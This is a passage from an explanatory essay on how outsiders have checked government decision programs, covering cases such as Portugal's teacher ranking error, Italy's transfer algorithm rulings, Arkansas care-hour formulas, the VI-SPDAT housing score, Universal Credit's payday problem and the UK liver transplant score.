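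In a simplified version, P is the professional score and S is the score on the school's criteria:

- **With the error:** result = 0.5 × P + 0.5 × S
- **On a common scale:** result = 0.5 × P + 0.5 × (S ÷ 5)

This treats 20 as the highest possible professional score, although a real teacher with long service could score higher. Two hypothetical candidates swap ranks when the scales are made equal.

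| | Inês | Rui |
|---|---|---|
| Professional score, out of 20 | 18 | 14 |
| School's criteria, out of 100 | 60 | 70 |
| Result with the error | 39 | 42 |
| Result on a common scale | 15 | 14 |

Inês leads by a fifth of the professional scale and trails by a tenth of the school's criteria scale, so she should win if the two count equally. With the error, the school's criteria can contribute up to 50 points and the professional score only 10, so a nominally equal split gives the criteria five times the weight of experience and qualifications.

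A property test would have caught this before any teacher applied. Whether a school marks its criteria out of 20 or out of 100 shouldn't affect who gets the job. A tester could have converted the marks from one scale to the other, run the ranking again and looked for candidates who had changed places.

Experienced teachers noticed that less experienced colleagues had overtaken them, and their associations protested. The ministry at first defended the rankings. On 18 September 2014 the education minister, Nuno Crato, admitted the error in parliament and apologised to teachers, parents and schools. The head of the department responsible for school staffing resigned. The mistake was particularly embarrassing for Crato because he was a former president of the Portuguese Mathematical Society.

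Crato had given the impression that teachers who already had posts would keep them. But when the ministry ranked the candidates again in early October to correct the error, about 150 teachers lost jobs they had just started, and some had moved house to take them. Portugal gave the posts to the candidates with the better claim, even though the teachers who lost them had relied on the ministry's first decision. Ireland made the opposite choice with its mistaken grades in 2020.

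### Italy's transfers and the fight for the code

Italy hired tens of thousands of permanent teachers under a 2015 school reform and reassigned many of them in 2016 through a national transfer procedure. A program assigned teachers to posts based on their scores, family circumstances and preferred locations. Many teachers from the south were sent hundreds of kilometres from home, and some said that colleagues with lower scores had got places they had asked for.

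The teachers' union Gilda degli Insegnanti asked the education ministry for the program's source code. The ministry described how the procedure worked but refused to release the code, arguing that software wasn't an administrative document and that intellectual property law protected it. In March 2017 the regional administrative court for Lazio rejected both arguments and ordered the ministry to hand over the code. Because the program in effect made the decision, the court treated its code as a document that the people affected had a right to see.

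A description would not have been enough to check the transfers, because even an accurate one can leave out a decisive detail, as Boston's policy did with the processing order. Checking whether a program follows its rule requires the code or a way to run it.

Gilda gave the code to engineers from two universities in Rome, who criticised it as needlessly complicated, badly structured and hard to maintain. Such flaws are a reason to suspect errors, but badly written programs can still produce correct results. To show that a bug had deprived a particular teacher of a post, the engineers would have had to run the program on the 2016 data and check its output against the ministry's rules, which they didn't do in their preliminary report. Gilda had hired them to support its case, and no neutral expert repeated their work.

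There is a good argument that the program did not cause most of the long moves, because many of the new teachers came from the south while a large share of the vacancies were in the north. Suppose 100 southern teachers want to stay in the south, which has only 40 posts. Whatever program the ministry uses, 60 will have to leave. A faulty program could send the wrong 60, but the number of long moves would be the same.

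The number of teachers sent north is therefore very weak evidence of whether there was a bug. Better evidence would be a case where one teacher was sent away and another with a weaker claim got a post that the first had asked for. In Italy, even this does not necessarily show a bug, because the procedure handled different groups of teachers in successive phases. A teacher in an early phase could properly get a post ahead of someone with a higher score in a later one.

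The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled for the teachers without needing to resolve these questions. Its judgment 2270 of April 2019 concerned teachers hired under the 2015 plan who had been assigned to distant provinces. The judges accepted that a public body may use an algorithm, and saw advantages in using one for large numbers of routine decisions. But they held that an algorithm used in this way is an administrative rule, so the people it affects must be able to understand it and a court must be able to review it in full. Nobody could explain how the program had assigned the posts, and the judges found the procedure unlawful for that reason alone.

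In Judgment 8472, issued that December, the Council of State went further, using European data protection law to set out what authorities must ensure when they use an algorithm. People must be able to find out that the algorithm exists and how it reaches its decisions, a human must be able to check and overrule it, and it must not discriminate. The judges also refused to let the companies that built the program rely on commercial secrecy. They reasoned that a firm supplying tools for the exercise of public power has to accept the transparency that comes with that power.

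Other countries have given trade secrets more weight. *Case 3 Irrational Recruitment System* (2026), a comparative study of how courts would treat a job applicant who asks for a recruitment algorithm's code, explains that the parties to an Austrian case can inspect the file the authority sent to the court. The file includes the source code only in exceptional cases, and even then the court may withhold the code to protect business secrets.

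The Gothenburg claimant lost because she couldn't show what the program had done, whereas in Italy the ministry lost because the court expected it to explain its program and it couldn't. Under the Italian approach, secrecy hurts the case of the authority, which is the side that can end it, so authorities have a strong reason to keep proper documentation. But a court can strike down a procedure that nobody can explain without finding the fault, and the Italian court left open whether a correct program would have sent the teachers to the same provinces.

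### Skipped when a post reopens

Since 2021 the ministry has also used a program to fill most year-long posts for substitute teachers. Each province ranks its candidates by points. Candidates submit up to 150 preferences in the summer, before they know which posts will be free. The program fills the posts in several rounds, as schools report new vacancies or teachers turn down offers.

Each round begins where the previous one stopped. In an invented example with three teachers, Anna ranks first and lists only North school, Bruno ranks second and lists East, and Carla ranks third and lists both.

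| | Post available | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| First round | East | Passes over Anna, who didn't list East, and gives the post to Bruno |
| Second round | North | Starts below Bruno and gives the post to Carla |

Anna has the most points and asked for North, but the post goes to the candidate with the fewest points, and Anna has no job. The program treats her as having given up her turn because no post on her list was free when it reached her. If North had become free a week earlier, she would have got it.

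This program follows its written rule. Under the ministerial orders on substitute teaching, a candidate who can't get any listed post at her turn counts as having renounced the schools she left out, and later vacancies go to candidates below the last one already considered. It is reasonable to hold Anna to renouncing East, but the two provisions together also pass her over for a later vacancy at North, which was at the top of her list and which she never renounced.

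Moving down the ranking without going back is quick, and schools need teachers in September. Restarting from the top would be slow if teachers who already had posts could exchange them for better ones, since each exchange would open another vacancy. The program could avoid this by returning only to teachers who still have no post. In the example, it would consider Anna again in the second round and leave Bruno where he is, so no class would lose its teacher.

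Teachers also do better under this rule if they guess correctly where the vacancies will be. A teacher who is willing to work at only a few schools has to decide whether to list others as insurance. If Anna adds East, she gets a job she doesn't want instead of the one she wants.

Teachers in Anna's position can often find out what happened, because the province publishes the ranking and the appointments from each round. Some have sued, and labour courts have sided with a number of them, ruling that a candidate can't give up a post that doesn't exist yet. These rulings bind only the parties in each case. Ministerial order 88 of 2024 kept the rule for the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years, so candidates who lost out in autumn 2025 still had to take the ministry to court one at a time.

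## Benefits and housing queues: checking programs against the law and the records

Benefit programs determine how many hours of care a disabled person gets, which homeless people move into a flat first and how much money a family receives each month. Outsiders have checked these programs against the law and against records of what later happened to people. Researchers can rewrite the law as code and run it beside the official program. The records may show whether a score identified the people its designers wanted to find.

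### Hours of care in Arkansas

Arkansas pays carers to help elderly and disabled people wash, dress and eat at home. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person got, up to 48 a week for elderly people and 56 for younger people, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. In January 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services merged two schemes into one, called ARChoices, and began setting the hours with a formula. The federal government had approved the merger on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool.

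An assessor now filled in a questionnaire, and the program used about 60 of the answers to place the person in a category with a fixed number of hours (*What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, The Verge, 2018). According to *ARChoices*, a guide for clients from Legal Aid of Arkansas, the answers that mattered most covered treatments such as a ventilator, diagnoses such as cerebral palsy and diabetes, and the help a person needed to move in bed, use the toilet, get on and off it, and eat. Eating meant getting food into the mouth, so being unable to cook didn't count. Most people could get fewer than 40 hours.

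The formula came from InterRAI, a non-profit group of health researchers, and Brant Fries of the University of Michigan helped design it. A software company turned it into a program for the state and made two mistakes. It used a version that ignored diabetes, and it coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong hours, mostly too few. Legal Aid's lawyers and Fries established that these mistakes had occurred during a lawsuit over the cuts. A client who knew only her new number of hours could not tell whether it resulted from a coding error or a strict formula.

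The lawyers also found problems that fixing the code would not have solved. One assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems. Other people got very different scores from one assessment to the next, even though their condition hadn't changed.

About 4,000 of the 8,000 people in the scheme faced cuts, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by one of the lawyers. For people with conditions such as cerebral palsy or quadriplegia, the cuts ranged from 20 to 50 percent. Since the coding error for cerebral palsy affected only hundreds of people, most of the 4,000 probably lost hours because the formula allotted fewer than the nurses had. Fries said in the same article that he advises governments to let existing clients keep their old hours, or at least change them gradually.

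In May 2018 a state judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the formula because Arkansas hadn't given the public adequate notice before adopting it. His ruling didn't depend on whether the program was correct. Legal Aid wanted nurses to set the hours again, but a federal official told the state it couldn't give them that discretion, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The state later changed its method, but the disputes continued. *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (Legal Aid of Arkansas, 2023) describes the settlement of another lawsuit over cuts, by which time the scheme had grown to about 11,000 people.

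### A score for homeless people

American communities that receive federal money for homelessness must assess everyone who needs housing through one coordinated system. For years, many of them and many Canadian communities used a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), which the consulting firm OrgCode and the charity Community Solutions released in 2013.

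The second version for single adults gives up to 17 points for answers about health, safety, daily life and past homelessness. A score of 8 or more leads to an assessment for permanent housing with support services, and a score of 4 to 7 leads to one for short-term help with rent. Its developers meant it as a quick first screening to find people who needed a fuller assessment. Many communities instead used the scores to offer housing to the highest scorers first.

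A single answer can decide whether someone is considered for permanent housing. The questionnaire gives one point each for physical illness, mental illness and drug or alcohol use that meets its criteria, and a fourth point to anyone who has all three. Suppose Lena and Marcus both have all three and five points from other questions. Lena answers honestly, scores 9 and is considered. Marcus doesn't trust the interviewer and denies using drugs. He loses the point for drug use and the fourth point, so he scores 7 and is not considered.

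*Reliability and Validity of the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT)* used the records of 1,495 people assessed between 2014 and 2016 and found that total scores didn't significantly predict who would return to homeless services. That result is hard to interpret because the score also influences who gets housing. Suppose 60 percent of high scorers and 30 percent of low scorers would return without help, and supportive housing halves the risk. If only the high scorers get it, 30 percent of both groups return, and the score doesn't predict returns even though it measured risk correctly. Petry, Hill and colleagues, in *Associations Between the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool and Returns to Homelessness*, compared scores and returns in records from 2015 to 2018 and warned that such data can't provide a formal test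 of validity.

Evidence on reliability avoids this difficulty because it concerns whether the same person gets a similar score twice. The 2014–2016 records raised doubts about reliability too. NLIHC's *Research Identifies Limitations to Reliability of Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tools (SPDATs)* (2025), a summary by a housing advocacy group, describes a newer study of all four questionnaires in the family. The study examined how consistent the assessors were and also found limits to the questionnaires' reliability.

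Studies also found racial differences in scores. *CES Racial Equity Analysis 2019* (2019), prompted by complaints from housing service providers, found that white people had higher average scores than Black and Indigenous people and other people of colour. Homeless Hub's *Racial and Gender Bias in the VI-SPDAT* (2021) describes an analysis of more than 1,300 adults in a southeastern US city, where white women scored higher than Black women. These differences don't prove that the scores are wrong, since groups can differ in their needs. But the questionnaire depends on people telling a stranger about trauma, illness and drug use, and those with more reason to distrust officials may lose points as Marcus did.

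In January 2021 OrgCode announced that it would phase out the VI-SPDAT. A replacement can measure vulnerability better, but a community still has to decide whether to house the most vulnerable people first, or those who have waited longest, or those who would benefit most. Marcus's missing points are an error if the aim is to house the most vulnerable. A healthier person who has waited five years behind Lena disagrees with that aim, and a more accurate score wouldn't help him.

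Officials would still have to choose whom to prioritize if they abandoned scores. *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?* describes how officials usually rank people on waiting lists for housing vouchers without a predictive score. They choose which characteristics deserve priority, divide people into categories and rank the categories by hand.

### Rewriting French benefit law as code

About 5.5 million people in France receive housing benefits, which cost the state about €18 billion a year. Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022), in *Règles, calcul et politique*, set out to compare the official program with the law. They couldn't use its code, because the older part was public but unreadable and the newer part was unpublished and written in a proprietary language. The ministries that supervised the benefits agency had no access to the code either.

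The researchers wrote their own version in Catala, a programming language for legal rules. A lawyer and a programmer work through the law together and put the code for each passage directly beneath it, so the lawyer can check that the two match. The researchers took about 170 hours to turn 106 pages of law into 7,000 lines of code.

The law itself contained mistakes. One decree gave an amount as €459 instead of €59.47, and another lacked a table of figures. The government corrected both in July 2022. *Rules, Computation and Politics. Scrutinizing Unnoticed Programming Choices in French Housing Benefits* adds that developers had made small, unnoticed choices, such as simplifying a rule. The official application form asked for a child's date of conception, probably because that made the calculation easier.

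*Catala* (2021) reports an earlier, more direct comparison. It used a program for calculating French family benefits that is about 1,500 lines long, including the text of the law. The program agreed with the government's online calculator on the cases tried, but the calculator had no option for children in the care of social services, so the researchers couldn't compare those cases. They found one discrepancy between the program and OpenFisca, an open-source model of French taxes and benefits.

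*CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) automates the search for difficult cases. The tool runs the benefits program on one household and records which conditions determined the result. It then reverses one condition, works out a household that fits the new combination, and repeats until it runs out of combinations. The paper gives the example of a 20 percent income tax that falls to 10 percent for low earners and 15 percent for families with at least three children. The tool would soon try a low-earning family with three children and report a conflict, because the law doesn't specify which exception takes precedence.

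For French housing benefits on rented homes, the tool generated 186,390 test households in less than seven hours. It found one conflict between rules, which affects people who rent a single bedroom and share it with others. Merigoux had already found the conflict by hand, but officials considered the case unlikely and never decided which rule applied.

The researchers also planted errors in 20 copies of a simpler version of the program, and the tool found them all. But each error created either a conflict or a case with no rule. If a programmer had typed €459 instead of €59.47, the tool would have reported nothing, because every household would still have received an answer.

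Rewriting the law as code also forces programmers to settle questions the law leaves open. For example, someone born on 29 February may reach an age limit on 28 February or 1 March in a non-leap year. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) reports problems with the date calculations in Catala itself. The researchers changed the language to let programmers set the rule for rounding dates where the law provides one, and added a check for results that depend on the rounding.

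### Auditing a benefits website with invented families

In Pennsylvania, researchers could run the official program but not read it. The state's "Do I Qualify?" website tells people whether they are likely to be eligible for five benefits. Its answers aren't official decisions, so a family that gives up after a wrong one leaves no rejected application behind. Escher and Banovic (2020), in *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology*, asked for the code, and the state refused. They then audited the site in four steps:

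1. They built 68,983 realistic households, mostly from census data.
2. A script entered each household on the website and saved the answers.
3. A researcher trained in both law and computer science wrote the eligibility rules as code.
4. They compared the two sets of answers and looked for patterns in the differences.

| Benefit | Eligible under the researchers' code | Eligible according to the website |
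|---|---|---|
| Subsidised child care | 3,198 | 0 |
| Free or cheaper school meals | 3,310 | 4,230 |
| Food assistance | 21,568 to 26,945 | 21,071 |

The website rejected every household for child care. To rule out a fault in their script, the researchers entered ten eligible families by hand, and the website rejected those too.

The other errors took more work to explain. In one test family, the parents earned $39,000 and their 16-year-old son earned $5,000. The income limit for food assistance was $41,200, and the rules exclude a schoolchild's earnings, so the family qualified. The website rejected them until a researcher changed the son's income to zero. It also offered school meals to a family of five with an income of $828,500, although the limit was $55,815.

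Some disagreements didn't show a bug. The website wrongly rejected 16 households because it never asked about foster children, who qualify for free meals whatever the family's income. Its designers may have left the question out to keep the form short. For food assistance, the researchers gave a range because the website didn't ask about all the expenses families can deduct. The researchers' own sources could also be wrong. The state's manual for cash assistance still described a programme that had ended a month before the audit.

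### When both versions agree

A program can produce the right answer while misapplying the law. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) audited reference programs for a test of how well AI models apply legal rules. In one tax case, Alice supports her father Bob, and the law gives her a $2,000 exemption for herself and $2,000 for him. The program left out Alice's own exemption but counted Bob's twice, so it still reached the correct total of $4,000, and the test accepted the resulting tax. The same code would give no exemption to a taxpayer with no dependants.

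Testing several different households would expose this error, but someone would have to know the right answer for each. *Metamorphic Debugging for Accountable Software* (Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and Trivedi, 2024) describes tests that avoid this problem by comparing two related cases. For instance, a couple in which one spouse is blind should never get less tax relief than an otherwise identical couple. The researchers used 16 such rules to test an open-source American tax program with tens of thousands of generated cases. They found three kinds of failure. In one, the program gave a credit for low earners to married people who filed separately and weren't eligible.

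Other checks start from real cases. Every month, American states draw a random sample of households that receive food assistance and check whether each was eligible and got the right amount. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) uses the 2024 reviews to simulate AI-assisted checks aimed at the cases most likely to contain errors. A random sample can reveal errors that nobody complained about, but the states' sample includes only people who receive the benefit, so it would miss families like those the Pennsylvania website discouraged from applying.

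### Two paydays in one month

All these comparisons assume that the law is right. *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems* (Merigoux, 2022) describes the programmer's task as capturing both "the letter and intent of the law". The British benefit Universal Credit followed the letter of the law but cost tens of thousands of working people money that the law was supposed to let them keep.

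The government calculates Universal Credit separately for each monthly assessment period, which starts on the day of the month when the claim began. Under the 2013 regulations, it counts the wages a person receives in that period. Parents and people whose health limits their work can earn a certain amount, the work allowance, before their benefit falls. Above that, at the time of the case, they lost 63p of benefit for every pound they earned.

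Employers usually pay early when payday falls on a weekend or bank holiday. Suppose Kelly is a single mother whose assessment periods start on the last day of each month, which is also her payday. In March 2018 the last day was a Saturday and the day before was Good Friday, so her employer paid her on Thursday the 29th. The period from 28 February to 30 March therefore contained two wages, and the next contained none.

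Kelly earns £800 a month, her maximum benefit is £950, and her work allowance is £192, the 2018 figure for a parent who also gets help with rent. With one wage, she loses 63 percent of £608 and receives £566.96. With two, she loses 63 percent of £1,408 and receives £62.96.

| | One wage in each period | Two wages, then none |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit for the first period | £566.96 | £62.96 |
| Benefit for the second period | £566.96 | £950.00 |
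| Total | £1,133.92 | £1,012.96 |

Kelly has lost £120.96, which is 63 percent of one work allowance, because she could use the allowance only once in the first period and had no wage to set it against in the second. The Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) contains a calendar for a claimant with these dates. In 2018, four of the twelve periods had no wage, three had two wages, and five had one. At Kelly's rate, four lost allowances come to £484 a year. That is close to the £500 a year that Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady and one of the four women who sued, told the court she was losing.

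The swings also harmed claimants. Erin Barrett, a hospital healthcare assistant, received more than £900 for some periods and as little as £55 for others, fell behind with her rent and went to food banks. Claire Woods hesitated to take a promotion and later chose less skilled jobs with paydays less likely to cause the problem. She also tried closing her claim and starting a new one, but under the rules she got the same dates again. The court thought the problem might affect 85,000 claimants.

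The government had discussed assessment periods at length before 2013, but the judges found no sign that anyone had told ministers about early paydays. In January 2012 the welfare minister had wanted to let people with monthly wages align their assessment periods with their payday. Officials had also proposed a trigger to flag sudden changes in income, but the final system included neither idea.

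In 2019 a lower court held that the government had misread its own regulations and should have adjusted for early wages. The Court of Appeal disagreed in June 2020, holding that the regulations did require the program to count wages when they arrived. Rewriting the regulations in Catala would therefore have given Kelly the same £62.96. But the judges unanimously ruled that failing to make an exception was irrational, because the result was arbitrary, affected many people and discouraged work, which the benefit was meant to encourage.

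The government argued that a change would cost at least £7.35 million and that automation needed simple rules. Lady Justice Rose replied that officials had amended the regulations many times "without fatally upsetting the computer". The legal scholar Jed Meers took the title of his commentary, *Fatally upsetting the computer*, from her remark. He describes the problem as a consequence of the computer system's design. That description is fair as long as the design includes the regulations, which the government had written for a machine to apply.

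A property test based on the benefit's aim could have found the fault before the first payment. Paying the same wage a day early shouldn't change someone's total benefit over a year. Running one claimant through an ordinary calendar, with its weekends and bank holidays, would have revealed the lost allowances. But someone first had to think of varying the payday, and nothing in the regulations suggested doing so.

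Osborne's *UC and 'double payment' of wages* explains that, since 16 November 2020, officials have been able to move one of two monthly wages received in the same period to another period. When an opposition politician asked about compensation for money already lost, the government replied by describing how it would treat such wages in future, as recorded in UK Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2020). At least one claimant had more success by appealing. In *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)*, an Upper Tribunal judge set aside four decisions from 2020 as unlawful, including two from before the Court of Appeal's ruling, and ordered the government to make them again.

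## Modelling studies of a waiting list: the UK liver transplant score

Researchers tested the score that ranks adults waiting for a liver transplant in the UK by calculating it for patients who were about equally ill but differed in age or diagnosis. The score put older patients well ahead of younger ones, and in its first few years it rarely selected people with liver cancer. A similar comparison, moving a claimant's payday by one day, would have exposed the fault in Universal Credit.

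Before 2018, each liver went to a transplant centre according to region, and the centre chose among its own patients by estimated need (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*). On 20 March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that allocates organs, introduced a national ranking for most adults. The ranking covers livers from donors who died of a brain injury, about half of the total according to a patient guide from the charity British Liver Trust. For each such liver, a computer calculates every eligible patient's Transplant Benefit Score, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

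### Days gained, up to a limit

The score is the difference between two predictions. One model, M1, predicts how long the patient would live without a transplant, and another, M2, predicts how long she would live with this particular liver. Each model produces a survival curve, which gives her chance of being alive on each future day. Adding up those chances over five years gives an expected number of days alive, which can't exceed 1,826. Someone with 1,600 expected days with the transplant and 300 without it scores 1,300.

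The five-year limit came from the data available. Statisticians developed the models in 2014 from patients who joined the list or had a transplant between 2006 and 2012, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's May 2020 committee paper, *National Liver Offering Scheme*. None of those patients could have been followed for ten years by then. In *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues quote the developers' explanation that five years of data "were readily available" and longer follow-up was not.

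An invented pair of patients shows what the limit does. For simplicity, suppose that doctors know exactly how long each would live.

| | Margaret, aged 65 | Zoe, aged 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life without a transplant | 1 | 3 |
| Years of life with a transplant | 15 | 40 |
| Gain counted over five years | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| Gain counted over a lifetime | 15 − 1 = 14 | 40 − 3 = 37 |

Zoe would gain far more from the liver, but Margaret gets it. The score counts at most five years of survival after a transplant, and both women reach that limit. Their ranking therefore depends only on how long each would survive without a transplant, and Zoe ranks lower because she would survive longer.

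In April 2025 seven patient organisations asked the agency to give more weight to years beyond the limit, now that more data exist (PSC Support, *NLOS Review*, 2025). A somewhat longer limit might not be enough, because with a ten-year limit Margaret still leads Zoe by nine to seven, and Zoe overtakes her only when the limit passes 17 years.

### Equally ill, but half the score

In 2024 researchers in Edinburgh measured the effect using data on 2,093 people with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit had assessed since 2002. Of these, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the list. The researchers combined the records with realistic synthetic data, calculated the scores and compared two age groups.

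| Median | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

UKELD is a British measure of liver disease severity based on a few blood tests. It and two other standard measures showed no difference between the groups, yet the older patients' median score was nearly twice as high. Almost all of that gap comes from M1, the predicted survival without a transplant, which differs by 598 days between the groups. Predicted survival with a transplant differs by only 26 days.

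M2 has little influence within each group either. For the middle half of the older patients, predicted survival with a transplant varies by 65 days (from 1,563 to 1,628), while predicted survival without one varies by 329 days. Narayanan and colleagues explain that about 85 percent of patients survive for five years after a transplant, so nearly everyone's expected survival in that period is close to four and a half years. As a result, the score mostly measures need, although it was meant to balance need against benefit.

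Some older patients could reach a score likely to bring an offer with a UKELD below 49, when their disease was still too mild for them to join the list. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60 to reach such a score. The American and Eurotransplant systems, which the study used for comparison, favoured neither age group.

These are modelled scores from one transplant unit, and they can't be used to establish how many younger patients died because of the ranking. They also depend on the accuracy of M1's predictions of how long people survive without a transplant, which are harder to check than the model's other predictions. Most patients leave the list within two years because they get a transplant, die or become too ill, so the records contain few deaths after that. A prediction of 861 days must include at least 131 days from beyond the second year, where the evidence is weakest, while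 the prediction for a typical older patient need not include any.

### Adding a tumour to raise the odds

The second fault was in how M1 handled hepatocellular carcinoma, the main cancer that starts in the liver. Statisticians had fitted M1 and M2 separately for patients with and without this cancer, so the score used four models. Each starts from the survival curve of a reference patient and adjusts it for risk. If the reference patient has a 70 percent chance of surviving the year, a patient whose risk of dying at any given time is 1.5 times as high has a 59 percent chance (0.70 to the power of 1.5).

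NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a committee paper of November 2021, shows that the two reference patients for M1 were very different. The one without cancer was a 51-year-old man with alcohol-related liver disease and a bilirubin level of 62. The one with cancer was a 57-year-old man with a single tumour of 2.6 centimetres and a bilirubin level of 22. Bilirubin builds up in the blood when the liver fails, so the second man's liver was working much better.

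Suppose the first man has a 70 percent chance of surviving a year without a transplant and the second man has an 85 percent chance. A new patient's blood tests give her 1.5 times the first man's risk and twice the second man's, since he is healthier. If she doesn't have cancer, her predicted chance of surviving the year is 59 percent. If she has the same blood tests and a tumour like the second man's, it is 0.85 squared, or 72 percent. The tumour raises her predicted survival without a transplant, which lowers her score.

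The error appears only when someone puts the same patient through both models. Someone reading the coefficients, the numbers that show how much each factor changes the risk, could find nothing wrong. Worse blood tests could raise the risk in both models, and a bigger tumour could raise it in the cancer model. Neither model has a coefficient for cancer itself, because everyone in one group has it and nobody in the other does.

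Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) reported in a letter to the *Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, that the real M1 predicted longer survival for patients with cancer, with everything else equal. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* describes a design that uses a single model for both groups instead of separate ones.

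### Counting deaths didn't help

NHS Blood and Transplant already knew from its monitoring that cancer patients were getting few offers. Its monitoring committee raised the matter, and in November 2019 the Liver Advisory Group, which oversees the scheme, agreed to review it. Statisticians then simulated 14 versions of the score with 1,194 patients, 21 percent of whom had cancer, and 559 donors from 2018–19. In the table, losses are patients who died or whom doctors removed from the list because they had deteriorated.

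| Version of the score | Livers for cancer patients | Losses | Years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use at the time | 26 (5%) | 49 | 4,086 |
| Newer data, earliest year as reference | 15 (3%) | 51 | 4,131 |
| Newer data, latest year as reference | 116 (21%) | 45 | 3,740 |
| Recommended version | 82 (15%) | 48 | 3,886 |

M1 took account of the year a patient joined the list. The program treated new patients as if they had joined in a reference year, a technical setting that was 2006, or 2009 for those with cancer. With the newer data, changing the reference year from the earliest to the latest moved about 100 of some 556 livers to people with cancer.

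Losses stayed between 42 and 52 in all 14 simulations, whether cancer patients got 2 percent of the livers or 24 percent. Judging the scheme by deaths on the list would therefore not have revealed a fault. Total years of life were misleading, because the four versions that nearly excluded cancer patients had the highest totals. The working group still rejected those versions as unfair to people with cancer.

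The totals come to less than three and a half years per patient, which suggests that this count also stopped at five years. If so, it had the same limitation as the score and could not have shown how much younger patients were losing.

Cancer patients actually received 66 livers that year, or 12 percent, more than twice the simulated share. The simulation gave each liver to the patient at the top of the ranking. One likely reason for the difference is that hospitals turn down many offers, so a real liver often goes to someone further down.

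The working group recommended a version with newer data, fewer factors and new reference curves for M1. It built the curves from published survival figures because the agency's records were thin after two years. Under the new version, older patients would also receive a larger share of the livers. People aged 60 or over made up 33 percent of the patients and had received 38 percent of the livers, and they would receive 45 percent. For adults under 50, the corresponding figures were 31, 28 and 24 percent. The group attributed the shift to the older age of cancer patients and still recommended the version.

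The revised score took effect on 4 October 2022, nearly three years after the advisory group agreed to the review. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, a monitoring report of October 2025, records one later adjustment, in May 2023, when the agency stopped using inpatient status in the models for people without cancer.

The same report mentions an ordinary software fault. When the agency updated its kidney and pancreas schemes on 11 September 2019, an untested change got into the liver program and affected how many patients appeared in the ranking. The agency removed the change after eight days. Staff could fix this fault without debating any patient's priority, which they could not do for the other two problems.

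### From a warning in 2015 to a patient with a calculator

A patient group had identified the age problem three years before the launch. In its response to a 2015 official consultation, which Narayanan and colleagues reproduce, the group wrote that "capping survival at five years in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". It also pointed out that young adults would have to compete directly with everyone else, and that someone who dies younger loses more years of life.

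*The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that the developers had tested the plan by simulation, comparing the existing system with ranking by need, by expected survival after the transplant and by benefit. In the simulations, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the list and produced the most years of life. Narayanan and colleagues argue that the simulations also contained clear signs that the score would not do what its designers intended, though they acknowledge that this is easier to see in retrospect.

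Public information mostly described the score's inputs. *National liver offering scheme introduced*, a 2018 notice from the patient charity PSC Support, explained that the score used a patient's age, blood tests and time on the waiting list, along with features of the donor. A list of inputs can't expose this kind of fault, because it lies in the target variable, the quantity that the formula predicts. A score using the same 28 inputs could rank Zoe first if it predicted years gained over a lifetime. Narayanan and colleagues think that the target often matters more for fairness than the inputs do, and that removing a sensitive input such as age is usually ineffective.

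Outsiders began to document the effect in 2023. The *Lancet* letter in March mentioned in passing that M2 contributed little to the ranking. In August, agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times* reported that younger patients had always waited longer and that the gap had grown since 2018.

Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who needed a liver, learned by accident that the score existed. Her doctors knew little about it and couldn't overrule it, and she had no right of appeal. When she asked the health service to explain the score, staff repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. She then found an online calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and co-author of the *Lancet* letter, with his team, and saw how strongly the score depended on age. The *Financial Times* published her story in November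 2023, more than five years after the score's launch.

Meredith didn't need the code or any statistical training. A similar tool could have shown parents in Gothenburg which distances the city's program was using.

The newspaper also quoted Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, who said that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. In the agency's simulation data for 2018–19, 51 percent of patients aged 17 to 29 had actually received a transplant, close to the 55 percent of patients in their sixties. The rate was lower for patients in their thirties and forties, at 39 and 38 percent. The scheme therefore did not shut young adults out completely. These figures don't necessarily contradict Trivedi's claim about scores, however, because some younger patients may have got livers that hospitals had declined for people above them.

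### The case for the score

Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years, and that survival after transplants did not get worse. Later results are more mixed. Before 2018, 10 to 11 percent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. According to the monitoring report, the figure has since varied by year from 6 to 12 percent. The national ranking was introduced at the same time as the score, so some of the early improvement may have come from sending livers to sicker patients in other regions.

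Some clinicians rejected the criticism in a *Lancet* reply, *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023). According to a commenter on Narayanan and colleagues' essay, they argued that younger cancer patients tend to have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant if the cancer returns. That could justify giving some of these patients lower priority, but not a model in which a tumour improves the same patient's predicted chances of surviving without a transplant.

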